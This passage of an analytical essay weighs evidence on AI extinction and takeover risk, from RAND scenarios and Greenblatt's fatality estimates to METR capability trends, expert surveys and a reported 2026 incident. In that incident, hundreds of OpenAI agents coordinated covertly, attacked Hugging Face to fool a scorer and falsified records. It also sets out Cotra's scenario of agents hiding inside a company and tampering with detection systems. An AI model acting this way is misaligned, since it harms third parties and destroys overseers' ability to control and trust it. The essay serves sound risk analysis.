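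The last requirement is the hardest to meet at present. Because AI still depends on people for electricity and repairs, an AI that killed most of them would probably shut down before it could kill the rest. Even an AI that didn't mind shutting down would have to keep running long enough to hunt for survivors. Better robots could change this. Another RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings. But taking over existing robots is much easier than doing without people. The robots would wear out, and replacing them would require mines, factories and chip plants that also ran without human workers.

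Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgment about how much risk the benefits are worth, and the scenarios don't support either side. He also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These recommendations follow more directly from the study, since they would also help against a human attacker.

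### Routes that nobody has listed

A scenario study can show that, under certain assumptions, a particular method could not cause human extinction. Limits on matter and energy apply to any attacker, however intelligent, so no attacker could make 12,000 warheads cover all the world's farmland. This result depends on the size of today's arsenals, and an AI with years to build more weapons would not face the same limit.

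What a study of this kind cannot show is that every other route is closed too. Vermeer and his colleagues chose three threats that people already regard as existential risks. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that people could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of them. It adds that a superintelligence could prepare many at the same time, and only one would have to work. If an AI had ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

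1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

But plans for killing everyone are unlikely to be independent. They would all need electricity, chips and secrecy, and the first failure would alert people to the rest. If all ten depended on the same vulnerable data centers, together they might be little more likely to succeed than a single plan. The 10% is also invented, because neither RAND nor MIRI estimates how likely any particular route is to succeed.

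The appeal to routes the study didn't list is also weak because nobody can test it. Someone could make it whatever RAND had found, even if the team had examined thirty threats and ruled them all out. It is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that another route exists.

MIRI names one specific route to extinction that the RAND team didn't examine. A superintelligence might build machines that make more machines, doubling their number repeatedly until their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within a few months. The RAND report says extinction is implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", but this applies only to nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. In MIRI's route, the AI could cause extinction without intending to. The route is speculative for now because it depends on a self-sustaining industrial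 system that nobody has built.

### An AI that is already in control

Critics of the RAND study object that it has the order of events wrong. In its scenarios, an AI attacks people who still run the world, whereas conquerors usually take control first and rarely need to kill many people to do it. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way would face no deadline and no organized opposition. It could build its own power stations first and then kill people openly, over centuries if it wanted to, and people in remote villages would be no safer than those in cities.

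This objection assumes that people have already lost control, without explaining how. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already had bombers, tanks and soldiers to occupy their cities. An AI would have to acquire something equivalent while people could still cut its power and might stop it. People might instead hand over control peacefully, as in the gradual scenarios, but that also needs an argument.

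The critics are still right that the study leaves something out. Extinction risk from AI has two parts:

P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) + P(extinction without takeover).

The RAND team worked almost entirely on the second part. Its findings suggest that it would be very hard for an AI to exterminate people who were free to resist. They provide little evidence about how people would fare under an AI that had already won, though the skeptical tone of Vermeer's article might lead a reader to think otherwise.

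### Why an AI in control might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rejects the hope that a misaligned AI with no interest in people would leave them alone after taking over.

MIRI argues that an indifferent AI would have other uses for the air, sunlight and water that people depend on. The AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable through its industry, and it might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

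Some hope that people would survive as an AI's trading partners. By the economic law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. This is a good answer to the economic argument, but horses still exist, and MIRI accepts that their survival came to depend on how fond people were of them. By this analogy, people's survival would depend on whether an AI was even slightly fond of them.

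### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, but he thinks it would probably have a reason. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years and would kill, on average, about half of the people now living.

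He mainly argues that an AI that cared about people only a little might still keep them alive, because it would lose so little by doing so. Keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month. For a civilization that was going to spread through space, that delay might mean losing less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. However, the AI might keep people in a shelter on a ruined planet.

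Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least this small motivation at 85%. It might have picked up some concern for people in training, or it might expect a reward from others who cared about them, such as aliens it met later. A small motivation might still not be enough. The AI could be too impatient to accept any delay, or be in a race with other AIs, or simply never get around to it. He gives these problems a 20% chance, which he lowers to 15% to allow for AIs that care a great deal. The chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient is then

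0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

This leaves roughly a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself. Together these come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

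0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about four billion people.

The reasoning behind Greenblatt's figure for the takeover itself complicates the RAND findings. He thinks a less powerful AI would be likely to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to win without doing so. A weaker AI would therefore have more reason to kill but less ability to kill everyone, and an AI of intermediate power may be the most dangerous to people alive during the attempt. His figure also includes deaths from failed takeover attempts.

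All of these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The result is especially sensitive to the 85% chance that the AI would care at least slightly. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. At 12%, with Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, the chance that the motivation fails to protect people rises from about 28% to about 90%. People who agree on nearly everything else can therefore reach very different estimates of whether humanity would survive, based on guesses about the motives of an AI that doesn't yet exist.

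### Whether slight caring is enough

A reader of another copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring a little about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a living Earth might likewise always find something it wanted more, since even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy.

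Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to make the actual sacrifice. He said that people often care this way and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This reply makes his position consistent but the 85% harder to defend, because the AI must now have a particular kind of concern for people, not merely a faint preference. Critics in the same discussion doubted that advanced AIs would share this human trait.

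Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the chance of AI keeping humans alive is very small. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim certainty, and they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, two of their central points are that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly.

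In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared a little about humans would probably care in the wrong way, because its preferences would affect one another. People who love nature might still rid it of parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to alter it first. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

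The examples are convincing as an argument that slight caring would seldom produce a future people would choose, but less convincing as an argument for extinction, because people survive in several of them. Living under the fixed values of the 2020s would be a kind of lock-in and could be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense, but nobody would have to die. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, so he would count some of the "edited" humans as dead.

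Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their work will destroy the world, but the complaint is largely fair. It also applies to Greenblatt. He improves on Yudkowsky and Soares by breaking his reasoning into steps that others can dispute one at a time, but he has no data on how an AI would treat people after a takeover. He says the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover shouldn't greatly affect what anyone does now, because people would have lost control of their future either way.

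## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

Researchers can observe what AI systems do now, but not how one would treat people after a takeover. The species argument depends on AI systems having broad abilities, acting as agents, pursuing goals that conflict with people's, and having enough power to prevail. In 2026, researchers published new evidence on ability, autonomy and goals. That July, hundreds of AI agents worked together in a way their developer had not allowed.

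### Time horizons

METR measures how well AI models work on their own using what it calls a time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take much less than ten hours to do a task of that length.

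The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year. If the trend continued, the number of doublings needed to reach a year's work would be

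log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2,

and 6.2 × 3.6 months is about 22 months, which points to the autumn of 2028.

Errors in the 27-hour figure wouldn't change that date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours but shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In early 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress at the current pace (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

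It is much less certain that the trend will continue. A rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, slower than one every 3.6 months, though METR changed the tasks in between. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the length by ten. These results don't show how much harder a year-long task is than a 27-hour one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how many times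 better.

The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. Developers have trained models most heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the acceleration described in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

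Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would add 18 months to the 22 months if ability at real work grew as fast as METR's horizons. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly. Some tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible or badly described, which would make the models look worse than they are, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

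If models did reach 2,000 hours on schedule, they could complete about half of the year-long projects in a test. That would not mean they would dominate humanity, since millions of people can manage a year-long project without gaining that kind of power. A company could cheaply run many copies at once, which would make a difference, but their power would still depend on what people let them control and on what they were trying to do.

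### Paid work and small errors

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

Time horizons had already passed an hour by then, so success on METR's tasks evidently didn't carry over to most freelance work. But the result is more than a year old, and if horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since, they have grown about twelvefold. The 2.5% figure is therefore probably far too low for current models.

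A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails at about half of tasks of that length, and most employers would want it to be more reliable before letting it do one unsupervised.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so this calculation is pessimistic. Still, inconsistency is a serious handicap for a single AI trying to take control in secret, since one blunder could expose it. A thousand agents that share whatever works can tolerate many more failures.

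### Pleasing the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This may produce a model that does what its developers want, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching their behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

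Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research separated the two by giving models false beliefs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

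| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Told that the grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar trend appeared on much more trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users and developers.

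The belief that the researchers planted doesn't fully explain the bad behavior. Both versions learned from the same kind of documents, but the late one reacted about five times as strongly, a difference that the reinforcement learning between the two versions can explain. The late version also broke its promise about as often before any training on the documents as it did after they taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents evidently didn't teach it to break promises.

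Because the experiment planted the belief, it can't show how often the conflict arises by itself. In ordinary training, the grader usually rewards roughly what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model behaves well. The experiment also followed only one training run, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had gone through safety training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations, without changing the underlying tendency, but they cite only preliminary evidence for this.

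Reward-seeking is clearly misalignment, but it is far from the goals the species argument requires. Like Katja Grace's chess player, a model that pursues only a high score on its current task has no obvious use for large-scale power. The danger is that a model might target the grading process itself, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI confirmed that figure, according to the Washington Examiner's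 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Within hours, agents could produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had inferred from a research paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

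METR inferred these motives from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. These counts are rough because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

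The agents' cooperation is more remarkable than their motive. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little time left, asking them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances of passing. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been active on the message board for some hours, and more than 90% of them took part. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part and called it malicious.

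The cooperation was also often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them replied. METR found that the agents together achieved things a single agent probably could not have, but that they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period.

As far as METR could tell, the attack faded before anyone deliberately stopped it. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days, but OpenAI had excluded those events from METR's investigation.

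The break-in hit another company's working systems without permission. On Bostrom's grid, it was a local, endurable harm. METR didn't assess the damage, so "recoverable" here means mainly that people regained control. Hugging Face could still revoke the agents' access, and OpenAI deactivated the model.

### Halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, finds the incident alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she compares it with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up the answers. Starting from that point, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

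In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and tamper with the systems that should detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which the agents recruit into the operation. As the company hands more of its work to these models, the operation gains control of the company and of future AI. Governments and armies may by then depend on the same systems, which would let the operation seize hard power. In August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

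The jump she describes was real and large in scale, cooperation and ambition. But the "50%" isn't measured on any scale, and nobody knows whether the second half is as easy as the first. The later steps depend on people continuing to hand over work for months or years without noticing anything wrong. The July agents also fell far short of the RAND researchers' requirement that an AI keep running without people, since they lost their access as soon as a company revoked it.

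Cotra's best argument concerns concealment. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries. The false entries that investigators noticed were small and obvious tests, and Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. But the same techniques would work on records that people read, so agents that did want to deceive people would already have had useful methods for doing so.

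### A badly designed test

The incident can also look like the result of a bad test and poor security. OpenAI told agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, and let them run for days. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because the test was meant to measure hacking. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, argued that ExploitGym should be retired because every impossible task pushes an agent towards cheating. Another commenter was amazed that nobody at OpenAI seemed to be watching.

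OpenAI had already seen signs of this problem. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that they were already using to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some of its tests, wiped the system and approved a restart on July 7, but by the next day agents were using the new copy to communicate. This looks like an ordinary failure to fix a known problem, and better isolation might have prevented the whole incident.

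Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, however. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, that makes at least 6,000 agents. Only about 1,200 agents used the message board, so at most a fifth of those with impossible tasks used it. The others may have lacked the time or ability to find it, or may have belonged to models less inclined to look. METR doesn't give the figures needed to determine why.

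The behavior also wasn't confined to one test. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many of these also involved cheating on tasks, so they may share a cause in how companies train and test models, which would be more worrying than one badly designed test.

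The two explanations are compatible. Poor security explains how the agents got out, and impossible tasks help explain why they cheated. Neither explains why so many agents went ahead with the attack even though they recognized it was out of bounds, which matters most for losing control. However, everything the agents did was aimed at a test score. They showed autonomy, misaligned goals and joint action, but not the large, long-term goals that the species argument requires, and they had far too little power to keep what they had taken.

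### What would help to decide

The most useful experiment would be to repeat the test without the impossible tasks and with the agents properly isolated from real companies, but still leave them a forbidden way to communicate. If nearly all of them did their own work and didn't use the forbidden channel, that would suggest the original test's design mostly explained the agents' behavior. If hundreds still organized to tamper with the scoring, the design would explain much less. Researchers could also truthfully tell some agents that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents that were trying to get a passing score should then submit the answer and stop.

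Cotra's reading would have more direct support if agents hid their activity from people when no score was at stake, kept a project going after their own tasks had ended, or tried to prevent a shutdown. It would matter a great deal whether released models with their normal safeguards did any of this during ordinary work. The July agents did pass projects on to one another as their time ran out, but these were projects for cheating on the test.

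Outsiders can't run these experiments on the model responsible. METR had no access to it, and OpenAI has said that its own researchers don't have access either. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded three of the most important questions: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

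The evidence may also become harder to collect. If agents remain as careless as they were in July, companies that monitor them properly should catch the next attempt early. Repeated early detection would support the view that this was a security problem with a known remedy. A long period without detected incidents would be harder to interpret, because agents might have stopped making such attempts or become better at hiding them.

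## What surveys and forecasts say, and what they count as catastrophe

Tests of current models can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so people who want a number usually ask experts. The answers range from about 0% to 99.99%. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from people estimating different things. A 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years is a different claim from a 10% chance that people someday lose control of their future.

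### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), and randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the question.

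| What researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. About one in twenty of those who saw the first version said 70% or more.

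The answers to the second version should not be higher than the answers to the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline in the third version made little difference. Either researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

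AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" only 9%, although that category is at least as broad as the outcome in the table. About two-thirds of researchers thought good effects were more likely than bad ones.

The question behind the 5% covered disempowerment as well as extinction, though headlines reported the figure as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share was low, because a number of respondents described other outcomes in their written comments. The 5% is therefore an estimate of existential risk in roughly the wide sense, and the risk of extinction alone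 can't be determined from the survey.

### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

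His point about the assumption applies to the question about long-run effects, but not to the three versions in the table, which don't require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. The 5% figure therefore doesn't depend on the assumption. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She considers the forecasts rough estimates and a reason for more dedicated work on the subject.

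Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that AI Impacts never specified how AI would cause extinction. This is a weakness, because two researchers who both answer 5% might have different events in mind, such as an engineered plague and a gradual handover of power to machines.

People who already feared AI may also have been more likely to reply, since 85% of those invited did not. Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the median, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the estimates, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as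 everyone else.

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that such answers can be extremely unstable. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once. If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, she would also expect AI researchers who had thought hard about the subject to give lower numbers, but theirs are slightly higher.

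AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures predate most of the progress in AI agents, so they are best read as a record of what respondents thought at the time.

### The same question put to language models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered between 0% and 70%. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

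Language models' agreement on a figure near 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys and the arguments about them, and developers then train them in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

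A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The 241 models then carry as much information as

241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent ones. Asking another thousand similar models would hardly help.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The more expensive models may assess the danger better, or they may have learned more from what worried people write. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

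### Fewer than 5,000 survivors

In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a catastrophe as existential if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median AI expert gave AI a 3.9% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, according to a report in The Economist quoted in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*.

In principle, anyone could check whether this has happened by counting people. The threshold is awkward because a disaster that left 4,000 people alive would count, even though Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A definition based on population also leaves out a takeover that kept eight billion people comfortable but permanently powerless.

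The tournament's 3.9% and AI Impacts' 5% measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Nor does the gap between them show that experts give survivable disempowerment about a 1% chance, because different people answered and the tournament's forecasts had a deadline. AI Impacts also had doubts about the participants' expertise, since the tournament's organizers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert although he wasn't one.

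Estimates also varied widely around the median. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave estimates roughly ten times lower than the specialists. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

The institute's newer project is a panel of experts and superforecasters that it has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The first three rounds were about AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and effects on society, so they don't update the 3.9% figure.

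A forecast can be misread when it is reported without the question that produced it. For example, the institute reported a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, and readers naturally took it as the chance of rapid progress. The institute had actually asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that events most closely matched that scenario. A panelist could answer 23% while feeling sure that most colleagues would choose a slower scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

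### Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's coin flip

Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare, because people often give them in conversation without defining the outcome. A person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe is often called their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. It lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate of 10 to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

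In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the condition "without proper safeguards". If the estimate assumes that condition, Hubinger's overall figure should be lower, because people might put proper safeguards in place.

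In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He considers a takeover in that time "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. His definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), is that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

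Someone who averaged Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 50% would get 30%, which isn't the probability of anything. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, and Christiano about people losing control within three, on the assumption that nobody slows down. To compare them, we need the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 25% gives

0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125,

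or 12.5%, which is close to Hubinger's figure. Two warnings that look five times apart could therefore come from people who largely agree. But someone who thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone would turn Christiano's coin flip into an extinction risk of nearly 50%. The comparison is rough in any case, because Greenblatt allowed 300 years for the deaths.

Even Christiano's own numbers need care. In an interview later that month, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A steady 10% a year comes to only

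1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

over three years. That doesn't contradict the coin flip, which assumes full speed, and Christiano expects much of the risk to come later than the first year. But a headline with only one of the two numbers would give a very different impression from a headline with the other.

Wells writes in a subheading that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passages Wells quotes, Christiano made the weaker claim that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50%. Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

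### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's estimate is easier to examine because he published its parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had come true. In simplified form, they are:

| Step | Probability |
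|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
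| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

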